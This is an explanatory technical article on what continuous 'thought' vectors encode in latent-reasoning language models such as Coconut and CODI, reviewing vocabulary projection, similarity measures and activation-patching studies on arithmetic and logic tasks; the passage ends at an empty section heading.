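# What continuous thought vectors encode during latent reasoning

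## Continuous thoughts and the models that produce them

A continuous thought is a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, that a language model computes and then uses as its next input, where an ordinary model would take in a word. A model can use these vectors to work through several steps of a problem without writing them down. It answers faster than a model that reasons in text, but it leaves no written reasoning for a person to check. Since the end of 2024, researchers have tried to find out what the vectors contain. They may hold intermediate sums, several branches of a search at once, or a compressed form of the reasoning a person would write, or they may hold nothing that the answer depends on.

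Nearly all the evidence comes from small models. The smallest in regular use is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest are Llama models of about 8 billion.

### Tokens, embeddings and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model's input matrix stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called its embedding, and the model first looks up the embedding of each token in the text. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. In each layer, every position gathers information from the positions before it through a mechanism called attention, and the layer produces a new vector for that position. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state, and in GPT-2 Small it has 768 numbers.

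Above the last layer sits the output matrix, *W*, which has one row per token. Multiplying the last hidden state at position *t*, written $h_t$, by this matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The model picks one token from this distribution, looks up its embedding, adds it to the input and starts again. The picking step throws a good deal away. $h_t$ may have favoured three tokens almost equally, but the next input records only the winner. (Later positions can still reach the hidden states at position *t* through attention, so the rest is not wholly lost.)

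The input and output matrices have the same shape, so a designer can use one matrix for both. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended this "tying" because it made models smaller and improved their predictions. GPT-2 ties its matrices, but untying has become more common in models with several billion parameters, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026). *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 models, which appear in many experiments on continuous thoughts, as tied.

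Tying matters here because training aligns the last hidden state with rows of the output matrix. If those rows are also the input embeddings, a hidden state fed back as input is in roughly the coordinates that the first layer was trained on. Without tying, this is not guaranteed. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two matrices of OLMo-1B, an untied one-billion-parameter model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012 between a token's input and output vectors, which is close to no relation. Fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other raised the figure only to 0.574.

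Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, suppose a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% get a promotion and another 10% get a bonus. To find how many get neither, the model writes that 600 × 30/100 = 180, 600 × 10/100 = 60, 180 + 60 = 240, and finally 600 − 240 = 360. The model runs through all its layers again for each token and can use the earlier results, so it can carry out longer computations than one pass allows. However, it also needs a pass for each of the many tokens that only make the sentence read well.

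### Coconut's change to the loop

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) describe Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), a method that feeds the model's last hidden state directly back in as the next input. Until the continuous thoughts end, the model doesn't score tokens, choose one, or look up an embedding.

Suppose a question has *n* tokens and the model gets *K* thoughts. The sequence of vectors that enters the first layer is then

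$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n),\; e(b),\; z_1, z_2, \dots, z_K,\; e(d),\; e(a_1), e(a_2), \dots\,]$$

Here $e(\cdot)$ looks up a token's embedding, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the question, *b* and *d* are the markers that open and close the silent phase, $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the thoughts, and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer. The first thought, $z_1$, is the last hidden state at the opening marker, the vector from which the model would normally choose its next token. The model instead takes $z_1$ as input at the next position, where the last hidden state becomes $z_2$, and so on. After *K* rounds, the model receives the closing marker and writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

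Hao and colleagues tried ending the latent reasoning phase either with a small classifier that determines when to stop or after a fixed number of thoughts. Both methods worked about equally well, so they kept the fixed number. The last hidden state needs little or no rescaling before it is fed back into the model, because it has already passed through the final normalisation and its values are not too large.

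The change also affects training. Training sends an error signal backwards through the network, and this signal cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token. It can pass through a continuous thought, which is an ordinary output of the network, so an error in the answer can adjust every thought that came before it.

### Training Coconut in stages

Neither pretraining nor training on questions and answers alone teaches a model to use its own hidden states as inputs. Coconut therefore starts with written reasoning and gradually removes it. The schedule comes from *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, in which Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained models to multiply while deleting more and more of the written working, until the models gave the product without any written steps. Hao and colleagues replace the deleted steps with continuous thoughts.

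At stage 0 the model trains on complete chains of thought. At stage *k*, *k* × *c* continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, where *c* is the number of thoughts per step. For arithmetic *c* is 2. In the 600-employee problem, stage 1 replaces the first equation with two thoughts and leaves three equations and the answer in writing. Stage 2 has four thoughts and two equations, and stage 3 has six thoughts and only 600 − 240 = 360. Because some problems have more than three steps, a last stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes any remaining equations. In this example, it deletes the fourth equation without adding thoughts to replace it. For the logic tasks *c* is 1 and there are six stages, one for each possible step.

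The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is computed only on the remaining text, not on the question or the thoughts. At stage 1, training therefore favors thoughts that make the second, third and fourth equations and the answer easier to predict. Hao and colleagues stress that this does not reward a thought for compressing the step it replaced. A thought that left out the number 180 but carried something more useful would work just as well or better.

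The model's performance depends heavily on the schedule. When Hao and colleagues skipped it and trained a model directly on the final stage, the model solved 14.4% of the arithmetic test problems, fewer than the 16.5% solved by a model trained to answer with no intermediate reasoning.

### CODI's teacher and student

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) attributes Coconut's shortfall in arithmetic to its training in stages. A model that learns a poor thought early, or forgets a good one, carries the fault into every later stage. CODI instead trains in a single stage, using one network for two tasks, called teacher and student.

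As teacher, the network reads the question and learns to write the reasoning and the answer. As student, it reads the same question, produces six continuous thoughts and learns to write the answer only. A third loss connects the two tasks at one token, the colon in the phrase "The answer is:", which comes immediately before the answer in both. At that colon the teacher's hidden states reflect all the written reasoning, and training pulls the student's hidden states towards them in every layer:

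$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left|\,\mathrm{sg}[t_l] - s_l\,\right|$$

Training minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and the two tasks' own losses. Here *M* is the number of layers, and $t_l$ and $s_l$ are the teacher's and the student's hidden states at the colon in layer *l*. The sg ("stop gradient") means that this term moves the student's states towards the teacher's, but not the reverse. Before taking the difference, Shen and colleagues divide each layer's values by the spread of the teacher's values, since some layers have much larger values than others.

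The CODI paper justifies the choice of the colon with a short derivation. Without the softmax in the attention formula, the output at the colon is the sum of one part that depends on the question and the answer phrase and another that depends on the written reasoning. Reasoning then amounts to a shift in the hidden state, which a student can learn to reproduce. Real attention contains a softmax, so the derivation motivates the loss but does not prove much about trained models. The experiments provide better support. With GPT-2, CODI solves 43.7% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 24.5% without the alignment loss.

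Two details of CODI affect what its thoughts can contain. Shen and colleagues delete the last step of each written chain before training. If a step such as 600 − 240 = 360 stayed in, the teacher could copy 360 to the colon, and its hidden state there would hold the copied number and little of the reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7%. CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) writes the next input in both Coconut and CODI as $g(h_t)$, where *g* changes nothing in Coconut and is a learned function in CODI.

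### What neither method specifies

Neither training method specifies which thought should hold which step, or which candidates a thought should keep open. Coconut computes its loss on the text after the thoughts, while CODI computes its loss on the answer and at one colon. According to Shen and colleagues, CODI's training signal has to travel back through six or more steps to reach the first thought. If one thought holds the 180 promotions and another the 60 bonuses, or if a single thought keeps several branches of a search open, the model learned that arrangement without direct supervision.

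*SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later method, specifies what each thought must encode. During training it attaches a second model that must write out reasoning step *k* from thought *k* alone, and discards it afterwards. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) accordingly classes SIM-CoT as strong supervision and CODI as weak supervision. In the SIM-CoT paper's own runs on GPT-2, the method raised Coconut's arithmetic accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%.

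Weak supervision still trains these models on written reasoning. Coconut begins as a model that reasons in words, and CODI's student shares all its weights with a teacher that does. The phrase "reasoning outside language" describes how these models run more than how they learned to reason. When researchers decode a thought and find the number 180, it might be there simply because the model was trained on written reasoning that contains similar intermediate results.

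### Three sets of problems

Most experiments use the same three datasets, and they make very different demands.

GSM8k-Aug consists of school arithmetic problems such as the one about the 600 employees. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, made it by showing GPT-4 five random problems at a time from GSM8k, an existing collection, and asking for similar ones. The reasoning steps are equations without prose. The version that Coconut and CODI use has about 385,000 training problems, and the test set is the original 1,319 problems from GSM8k. Each answer is a number, so a model is unlikely to guess it correctly.

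PrOntoQA, introduced in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), is a dataset of true-or-false questions. In one example from the paper, Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, and no carnivore is herbivorous. The statement to judge is "Fae is not herbivorous", which is true because Fae is a carnivore. Every question has exactly one proof, and extra sentences make the answer harder to guess. The version used in Coconut's experiments replaces cats and carnivores with invented words such as "zumpus", so that knowledge about real animals doesn't help.

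Hao and colleagues created ProsQA as a task that requires more search. One problem includes the statements that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, and the answer is lempus. The problem's many other statements make this harder to work out. Every terpus is also a fompus, a gerpus and a lorpus, so there are four possible next steps from "terpus". Someone else in the problem, Alex, is a scrompus, so a model cannot rule out "scrompus" for having no connections. Drawn as a graph with an arrow for each "is a", the average problem has 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest route to the answer averages 3.8 arrows. The program that generates the problems ensures that a route leads from the entity to the right category and that none leads to the wrong one. It also shuffles the order of the two options.

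### The accuracies that started the debate

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each dataset. The last row of the table gives CODI's results on the same three tests as measured by Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

| GPT-2, accuracy in % | GSM8k | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
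| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| CODI (Dilgren and Wiegreffe) | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |

Coconut became famous for its results on ProsQA, where continuous thoughts beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues attributed the lead to a form of tree search in which a single thought holds several branches at once. Later studies found similar figures. Dilgren and Wiegreffe obtained 98.0% for Coconut and 74.2% for written reasoning, and Aswal and colleagues obtained 98.0% and 79.0%.

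The reason for Coconut's lead over written reasoning on ProsQA is less certain than the scores themselves. Written reasoning raised GPT-2's score by less than one point over no reasoning, so it is a weak baseline. The written steps often included arrows that were not in the problem, or followed real ones to the wrong category. With the larger Llama-3.2-1B as the base model, Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured 95.2% for written reasoning and 97.6% for Coconut, so most of the gap disappeared. Versions of Coconut that feed no hidden state back also come within two points of its ProsQA score.

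On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut scores almost nine points below written reasoning, though it doubles the score of a model without reasoning. It is also faster than written reasoning, taking 0.09 seconds per problem against 0.26. CODI closes most of the accuracy gap on GPT-2 but less of it on Llama-3.2-1B, where Shen and colleagues report 55.6% for CODI and 61.6% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues found that Coconut adds little to the larger models they tried. An 8-billion-parameter Llama, for example, scored 42.2% without reasoning and 43.6% with continuous thoughts. They suspect that long training on text makes the switch to vectors harder.

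Newer methods that produce their vectors differently have come closer to the accuracy of written reasoning. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) pass a whole block of vectors through the model several times and train each position to predict one token of the written reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, their model is within one point of written reasoning on GSM8k. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) refine random noise into a set of vectors and reach 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. Neither method feeds hidden states back into the model one after another, so findings about what Coconut's and CODI's thoughts contain may not hold for these vectors.

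### Four meanings of "encode"

Papers on these models often say that a thought "encodes" an intermediate result or a set of paths. "Encodes" can be used to make four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A thought is *readable* if some procedure turns it into words or numbers that match a step of reasoning. The usual procedure is vocabulary projection, which multiplies the thought by the output matrix *W* and lists the tokens with the highest scores. A thought is *superposed* if it represents several candidate next steps at once, such as all four possible steps from "terpus". It is *needed* if accuracy falls when researchers remove it or overwrite it with something uninformative, such as the average thought from other problems. It is *causal* if changing its content changes the answer. Researchers test this by activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from the run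 on one problem into the run on another and check whether the answer changes to match.

A restaurant's booking diary shows how information can have one of these properties without another. Each entry has a name, an hour and a telephone number. Anyone who opens the diary can read the telephone number, but on most evenings nobody dials it, and dinner would go ahead as before if the whole column were blank. The hour, by contrast, is causal, because changing a 7 to an 8 makes the staff lay the table an hour later. It may still not be needed, because the head waiter may remember when the party is due if coffee ruins the page. An entry with "7 or 8" in pencil is superposed, whether or not anybody ever prepares for both times.

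The same gaps can arise in language models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who recover whole chains of correct steps from thoughts, warn that finding a chain does not prove that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues add that a network often has more than one route to an answer, so a model that still does well without its thoughts may have relied on them when it had them. A model may also need a thought that researchers can't read. Vocabulary projection shows only what a single token can express, so it can miss a number that takes two tokens or a direction in the vector space with no word near it.

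## Reading one thought through the output vocabulary

Vocabulary projection, the usual way to read a continuous thought, carries out the scoring step that latent reasoning skips. Hao and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution plays no part in Coconut's reasoning, and that one can compute it anyway as a probe. For a thought *h*, the distribution is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h)$$

A researcher who takes *h* from a point before the model's final normalisation has to apply that normalisation first. Most researchers look only at the five or ten most probable tokens.

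### What a high score means

The top of the list is the token that the model would have written at that position if it had been reasoning in words. This is a sensible thing to look at, because pretraining shaped the last hidden state for exactly this use. The score of token *i* is the dot product of the thought with that token's row of the matrix, $w_i$:

$$w_i \cdot h = |w_i|\,|h| \cos\theta_i$$

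The length of the thought, $|h|$, is the same for every token, so the ranking depends on each row's length and its angle $\theta_i$ to the thought. In a model with tied embeddings, a high score for "30" therefore means the next input points in much the same direction as the embedding of "30".

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary decoding in a tied model, which uses the same embeddings for input and output, as a jump from the hidden state to the nearest embedding. ("Nearest" is exact only when all embeddings have the same length, because a longer one can score higher despite a wider angle to the hidden state.) Latent reasoning skips this jump, which changes little if the thought is already close to the embedding of "30". In CODI, the projection shows the thought before the small learned network changes it.

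The method can miss part of a thought, as a toy model with three tokens shows. In this model, the row for "30" is (2, 0, 0), the row for "40" is (0, 2, 0) and the row for "plus" is (1, 1, 0). The thought (1.5, 0.2, 3) scores 3.0 for "30", 0.4 for "40" and 1.7 for "plus", which softmax turns into 74%, 6% and 20%. The third number is the largest in the vector, but it has no effect on these percentages because every row has a zero in that place. The model's first layer receives all three numbers, so it can still use the third.

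Real vocabularies have no direction as empty as this. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so the full list of scores would normally be enough to reconstruct the vector, but the ten highest scores are not. A thought can have a large component in a direction where every row of the output matrix has a small one, and that component won't bring any token into the top ten. Dilgren and Wiegreffe list such directions as a limitation of their readings. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), information that matters for reasoning is also often spread over several thoughts. If two thoughts together determine a number but neither points towards its token, projecting them one at a time will miss the number.

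### Three crosswords and eight sudokus

Dilgren and Wiegreffe show the projections for a problem that a GPT-2 Coconut model solved correctly. In the problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku. Over a weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the question is how long she spent on them. The gold trace, the reference solution supplied with the problem, is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

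| Vector | Highest-scoring token | Some other tokens in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | answer marker | 3, 10, 30 |
| $z_2$ | **30** | 20, 300 |
| $z_3$ | end-of-text marker | "whereas", "plus" |
| $z_4$ | answer marker | 5, 8, 20 |
| $z_5$ | **40** | 44, 4 |
| $z_6$ | answer marker | 30, 332 |
| last hidden state after $z_6$ | **70** | 74, 370 |

This model writes the answer marker just before its final number. The marker ranks first in three of the seven lists. In $z_1$ it is followed by 3 and 10, and in $z_4$ by 5 and 8, which are the pairs of numbers the model has to multiply. The products appear one position later. The third thought yields nothing useful. "Plus" ranks tenth there and could be the operation of the last step, but "whereas" scores higher, even though no step of the solution uses it.

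The model discards the seventh vector, which projects to 70 and is where a person can read that number most plainly. The model takes in six thoughts and then the closing marker, so it never feeds the seventh vector back as input. Later positions can't attend to it either, because attention reaches only what enters each layer, and this vector is the output of the last one. They can still attend to the states from earlier layers at the same position, and the model may well take the answer from those.

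Someone who knows the solution can fit nearly everything in the table to it, which is a reason for caution. The table contains seventy tokens (seven lists of ten), and a few would match by luck in a problem about small whole numbers. The 30, 40 and 70 are more convincing than the rest because each comes first in its list and they appear in the right order. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measure how common such cases are by automatically searching the test problems for complete chains of steps, with chains from unrelated problems as a control.

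### The first case studies

In the earliest reading of this kind, Hao and colleagues decoded a single thought from one word problem and found tokens that matched intermediate values in the calculation. They wrote that the first thought often decodes this way and took this as a sign that thoughts represent reasoning efficiently, but they published only the one example as evidence.

For each of the six thoughts CODI produced in a sample problem, Shen and colleagues listed the five highest-scoring tokens and the ten earlier tokens that received the most attention. Some thoughts decoded to the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27, and the final answer was 9. When the second thought produced the 7, the model was attending to a "1" and a "7", which suggests that it had multiplied them. The thoughts between these results decoded to tokens that seemed meaningless. Shen and colleagues guessed that these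 thoughts were placeholders, or intermediate states in a calculation that needs more than one pass.

Among the problems that CODI answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference in 97.1% of those with one step, 83.9% of those with two and 75.0% of those with three. These figures are stronger evidence than individual examples, but they probably overstate how well the method works, because they exclude every wrong answer and because six lists of five tokens give each result thirty chances to appear.

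Shen and colleagues also tested whether CODI's thoughts contain more information than the tokens decoded from them. They trained GPT-2 to write only those tokens, such as "20, 7, 27", and then the answer. This model solved 34.0% of the arithmetic problems, and a version that also wrote the operators solved 35.7%. CODI solves 43.7%, and GPT-2 with full written equations solves 44.1%. Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns richer information than the list of intermediate results. They may be right, but CODI also trained on complete equations in its role as teacher, and the two comparison models did not. Some of the gap of eight to ten points could therefore come from better training rather than extra information in the vectors.

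### What the top ten tokens leave out

The projections rarely contain the operators that arithmetic needs. Shen and colleagues saw multiplication and subtraction signs in some of CODI's thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who studied both Coconut and CODI, found operators so rarely that they left them out of their search for reasoning chains. To reconstruct a step such as 10 × 3 = 30 without knowing the solution, they later tried all four operations on the available numbers and kept the ones that gave the right result.

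Projection cannot distinguish between two plausible explanations. The layers may do the multiplication within a single pass, in which case the thought needs to hold only the 30 and there is no operator to find. Or the thought may represent "multiply" along a direction far from the token "×".

Numbers that span several tokens cause a different problem. A model writes such a number over several passes, each of which takes the earlier pieces into account, but a thought gets only one projection, which can show one piece. Dilgren and Wiegreffe work around this by letting the first non-zero whole-number token stand for the complete number, so that "5" counts as 0.5. This makes matches easier to find but leaves it less certain which number was matched. For an experiment that required identifying every number exactly, they could keep only 460 of the 1,319 test problems, those with a valid reference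 solution and with numbers that were all different and one token long.

Two of the failed searches show why a missing token is weak evidence that the model did not represent the number. In one problem, 30% of 120 watermelons are ripe, written as 30/100 in the gold trace. The Coconut model's first thought contains a 30 but no 100, probably because the 30 already stands for the percentage. In the other, Grayson earns 6 cents from cans and 15 cents from bottles each week for four weeks. The model correctly answers 84, but the weekly total of 21 appears in none of the lists, although the tokens 2100 and 210 do. Perhaps the model computed (6 + 15) × 4 in one step without forming the 21, or perhaps it formed the 21 and the projection garbled it.

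The invented category names in ProsQA, such as "lempus", can also take more than one token. Hao and colleagues get around this by stopping the latent phase early, making the model continue in words, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a name. This measures what the model would write after a thought, which also depends on the question and the earlier positions, so one cannot attribute the result to the thought alone.

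The share of probability covered by the top ten tokens also varies from model to model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe counted how many tokens are needed to cover 90% of the probability in a typical arithmetic problem. Ten were enough for Coconut on both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and for CODI on GPT-2, but CODI on Llama-3.2-1B needed about 5,000. For that model, the top ten are a small sample, although the highest-scoring whole number still tends to be an intermediate result.

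The 90% is a share of probability, not of the vector's content. Softmax exaggerates differences in score, so a token that scores 5 points below the top token gets less than 1% of the top token's probability, even if the thought has a substantial component in the lower-scoring token's direction. A list of tokens that covers nearly all the probability can therefore still leave most of the vector undescribed.

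### Comparing thoughts with written steps

Another approach compares thoughts with the hidden states of a model that reasons in text, rather than with individual words. Chang and colleagues applied three such measures to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in one of the larger studies by model size. They also ran experiments that edit thoughts to change the answer. For each reasoning step in 1,000 problems from the GSM8k training set, they compared the last hidden state at the end of the written step with the average of a few neighbouring thoughts that a rule of thumb assigns to that step. Averaging avoids the assumption that each step has exactly one thought, but it also blurs any difference between adjacent thoughts.

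**Geometric similarity.** Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the arrangement of two sets of vectors. Let *Z* be a table with one averaged thought per row and *C* the table of the matching written-step vectors, both shifted so that their columns average zero. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Z, C) = \frac{\lVert Z^{\top} C \rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^{\top} Z \rVert_F \; \lVert C^{\top} C \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. One can get the same number by noting how similar each thought is to every other thought, doing the same for the written steps, and measuring how well the two sets of similarities agree. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either set of vectors leaves it unchanged.

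Chang and colleagues describe their scores as strong and conclude that latent and written reasoning share a geometry. However, a high score can arise without any shared reasoning, because both vectors in a pair come from the same question. For example, two problems about percentages may lie close together in both sets whether or not the thoughts contain any step of the solution.

The small sample is a more serious problem. Chang and colleagues compute CKA on batches of 64 steps, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama has hidden states of 4,096 numbers. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, each random vector is almost unrelated to the others in its set, so two random sets have matching patterns of similarity even when they are unrelated. For *n* pairs of unrelated random vectors with *d* independent coordinates of equal spread, the expected score is about $d/(d+n)$, which here is 0.98. Hidden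 states are far from random and vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but the paper gives no baseline for judging it.

*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a forum post that compares hidden states between ordinary language models, uses two standard remedies. The first is a debiased form of CKA, which corrects for this inflation. The second is a permutation test, which shuffles the pairing between the two sets many times and checks whether the true pairing scores higher than the shuffled ones.

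Chang and colleagues also train a linear map to predict each written-step vector from the matching averaged thought. They measure success by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, reached when two vectors point the same way. The map raises the similarity by 0.61, so the unmapped thoughts must have scored 0.39 or less. A plot in the paper also shows the unmapped thoughts and the written steps in separate clusters, so the thoughts are not copies of the vectors that written reasoning produces.

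Some of the improvement may have come from the map rather than the thoughts. A square matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million adjustable entries. It can match up to 4,096 independent pairs perfectly, even if the pairing is arbitrary, and 1,000 school arithmetic problems yield only a few thousand steps. A fair test would therefore score the map on problems it was not trained on, but the paper does not describe such a split.

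Even on new problems, a map can score well for the wrong reason. If all written-step vectors share a large component, a map that always predicts their average will get a high cosine without using anything specific to the problem. A map can also perform a reasoning step that the model hasn't. In the problem of the 600 employees, suppose a thought holds 180 and 60 as separate quantities. A linear map can add them and predict 240, though the model may not have added them yet. Training a second map on mismatched thoughts and steps would reveal whether the score comes from the shared average, but not whether the map did the addition.

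The lexical probe applies ordinary vocabulary projection to the averaged thoughts. Chang and colleagues report a top-1 token accuracy of 0.38, meaning that the highest-scoring token matched the written step in 38% of cases. They compare this with random guessing, which is a very weak baseline when the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. Because equations reuse the same few symbols, a probe that always output the most common one would easily beat chance. A better comparison would use steps from other problems, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe do with whole chains.

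Of the three results, this one still best supports the claim that thoughts are readable as words, because it uses only the model's own output matrix, so no extra training could have put the matching tokens there. But the result is much more modest than the paper's description of thoughts as "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process", since in the other 62% of cases the top word on the list was not the one in the written step.

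## Where arithmetic models keep intermediate results

Vocabulary projection can show that a thought points towards the token "8", but not that the answer depends on the 8. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested for both in one small model. In three-step arithmetic problems, they found the first intermediate value in the third of six thoughts and the second in the fifth. Accuracy fell when they overwrote either thought with an average of thoughts from problems with different values.

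The researchers trained a CODI version of Llama-3.2-1B to answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after reasoning in continuous thoughts. They filled 20 problem templates with numbers from 1 to 10, and most of their experiments used 1,000 of the resulting problems. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

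### Projection and attention

Cywinski and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies vocabulary projection to earlier layers as well as the last. For the team problem, 8 had a high probability at the third thought and 16 at the fifth, while most other tokens had low probabilities and made little sense. Across the 1,000 problems, the two intermediate values had high probabilities at these positions even when the model's answer was wrong. The final answer, 24 in the team problem, did not appear in the thoughts. The researchers attributed this to CODI's training on written chains that omit the last step.

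A forum post, *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, examined the same model and problem with a tuned lens, which learns a small correction for each layer before projecting. The lens showed a 10 in the odd-numbered thoughts. The post treats the 10 as the final answer, but the correct answer is 24, which the lens did not find. Since 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, the lens may have picked up a cruder calculation that ran alongside the right one.

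The evidence on attention comes from CODI models built on GPT-2. *neverix's shortform* reproduced the CODI paper's attention maps by averaging over all layers and heads. Odd-numbered thoughts projected to intermediate results, and while producing them the model mostly attended to the numbers used in the calculation. Even-numbered thoughts projected to seemingly random characters, and while producing them the model attended most to the previous thought. When a later step needed an earlier result, however, the model attended to the even-numbered thought that followed the result rather than the odd-numbered thought where the result was readable.

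*Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern as a cycle in which even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps calculate with them. Tampering with numerical features did the most damage at the even steps. Forcing the model to answer early showed that accuracy jumped after the odd steps.

This seems to conflict with Cywinski and colleagues' finding that values are stored at positions three and five, but the difference may be mostly in the numbering. The third thought carries the 8, and the pass that takes it as input outputs the fourth thought. Numbering passes by their output therefore places the stored 8 at step four.

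The architecture also suggests why a model might alternate. The 8 first appears at the top of the stack of layers, where later positions cannot attend to it. Feeding it back in moves it to the bottom, so every layer at that position can pass it on to later positions. On this account, a result takes two passes, one to compute it and one to make it available. The effect of stopping early is consistent with this. Accuracy rose notably once the model had taken in its fifth thought, but a sixth brought no improvement, even though the model had always had six in training.

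The vectors' geometry also alternates. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, tracked the thoughts of a GPT-2 CODI model on 8,792 arithmetic problems. Each step from one thought to the next tended to reverse the direction of the previous step, and the thoughts formed two dense clusters. *Latent reasoning sprint 4* reports a similar split between odd and even thoughts in the Llama model. Neither result shows what the two kinds of thought do.

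### Swapping a stored value

For their patching experiments, Cywinski and colleagues filled each template with ten combinations of numbers and overwrote one thought at a time. They replaced it with a random vector, an average of thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values, or an average from problems with different values. At positions three and five, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, while the different-value average lowered it. Neither average changed accuracy at the other positions.

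The table follows the team problem through the six thoughts. The roles are partly inference, because they are based on both these results and the attention patterns from GPT-2.

| Thought | Projects to | Probable role | Effect of an average from problems with different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nothing clear | unknown | none |
| 3 | 8 | holds 3 + 5 | accuracy falls |
| 4 | nothing clear | gives the model a pass in which to compute 8 × 2 | none |
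| 5 | 16 | holds 8 × 2 | accuracy falls |
| 6 | nothing clear | none found | none |

A fall in accuracy could just mean that the replacement disrupted the model's computation, so the researchers also checked whether the answer changed to a predicted value. For example, if the fifth thought holds 20 instead of 16 and the model adds that value to the 8, it should answer 28.

The model almost never gave the predicted answer without patching, and gave it much more often with the swapped thought than with a random vector. Patching also worked when the replacement was an average over different templates, which have little in common except the value. The fifth thought therefore affects the answer through the number it holds.

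The effect is limited, though, and Cywinski and colleagues describe the rate of predicted answers as not very high. They point out that they changed only one vector, and that the model could still partly work out the intermediate values and the answer from the 3, 5 and 2 in the question. They ran this test only on the fifth thought. If the model computes its second value from the third thought, replacing the 8 there with a 9 should produce 9 × 2 = 18 and an answer of 27. That result would be stronger evidence that the model uses each intermediate value to compute the next.

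In another experiment, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question but kept the problem's structure by averaging the model's activations over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original thoughts brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% for the intact question. Averaged thoughts from other problems with the same two values worked equally well, but those from problems with different values did not improve accuracy.

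The stored values are sometimes enough for a correct answer, but the model normally also uses a good deal of information from the question. Some of the shortfall in accuracy may come from templates whose last step needs a number directly from the question, because the blurring removes that number too.

### The positions without a readable value

Cywinski and colleagues did not establish what the other thoughts do. Because averages from other problems can replace them without harm, they suggest that these thoughts may carry out general mathematical work that doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The last two vectors seem to do nothing useful, since even random replacements there did not lower accuracy. (They count seven vectors in all, including one that comes out after the sixth thought has gone in.)

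The two-pass account offers a simpler explanation for the fourth thought. The model may need a pass at that position to multiply 8 by 2, but it can get both numbers through attention, so the input vector hardly matters. One could test this by overwriting the hidden states in every layer at the fourth position, as the researchers did at the fifth. If the model does the multiplication there, overwriting them should hurt performance even though replacing the input vector does not.

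*Latent reasoning sprint 2* reports that, in the same model, the token "Therefore" appears among the highest-scoring tokens only after the third thought. The post suggests that the model commits to an answer at the third thought and signals this at the fifth. This is hard to reconcile with the patching results, in which changing the number in the fifth thought changes the answer.

### Short chains and long chains

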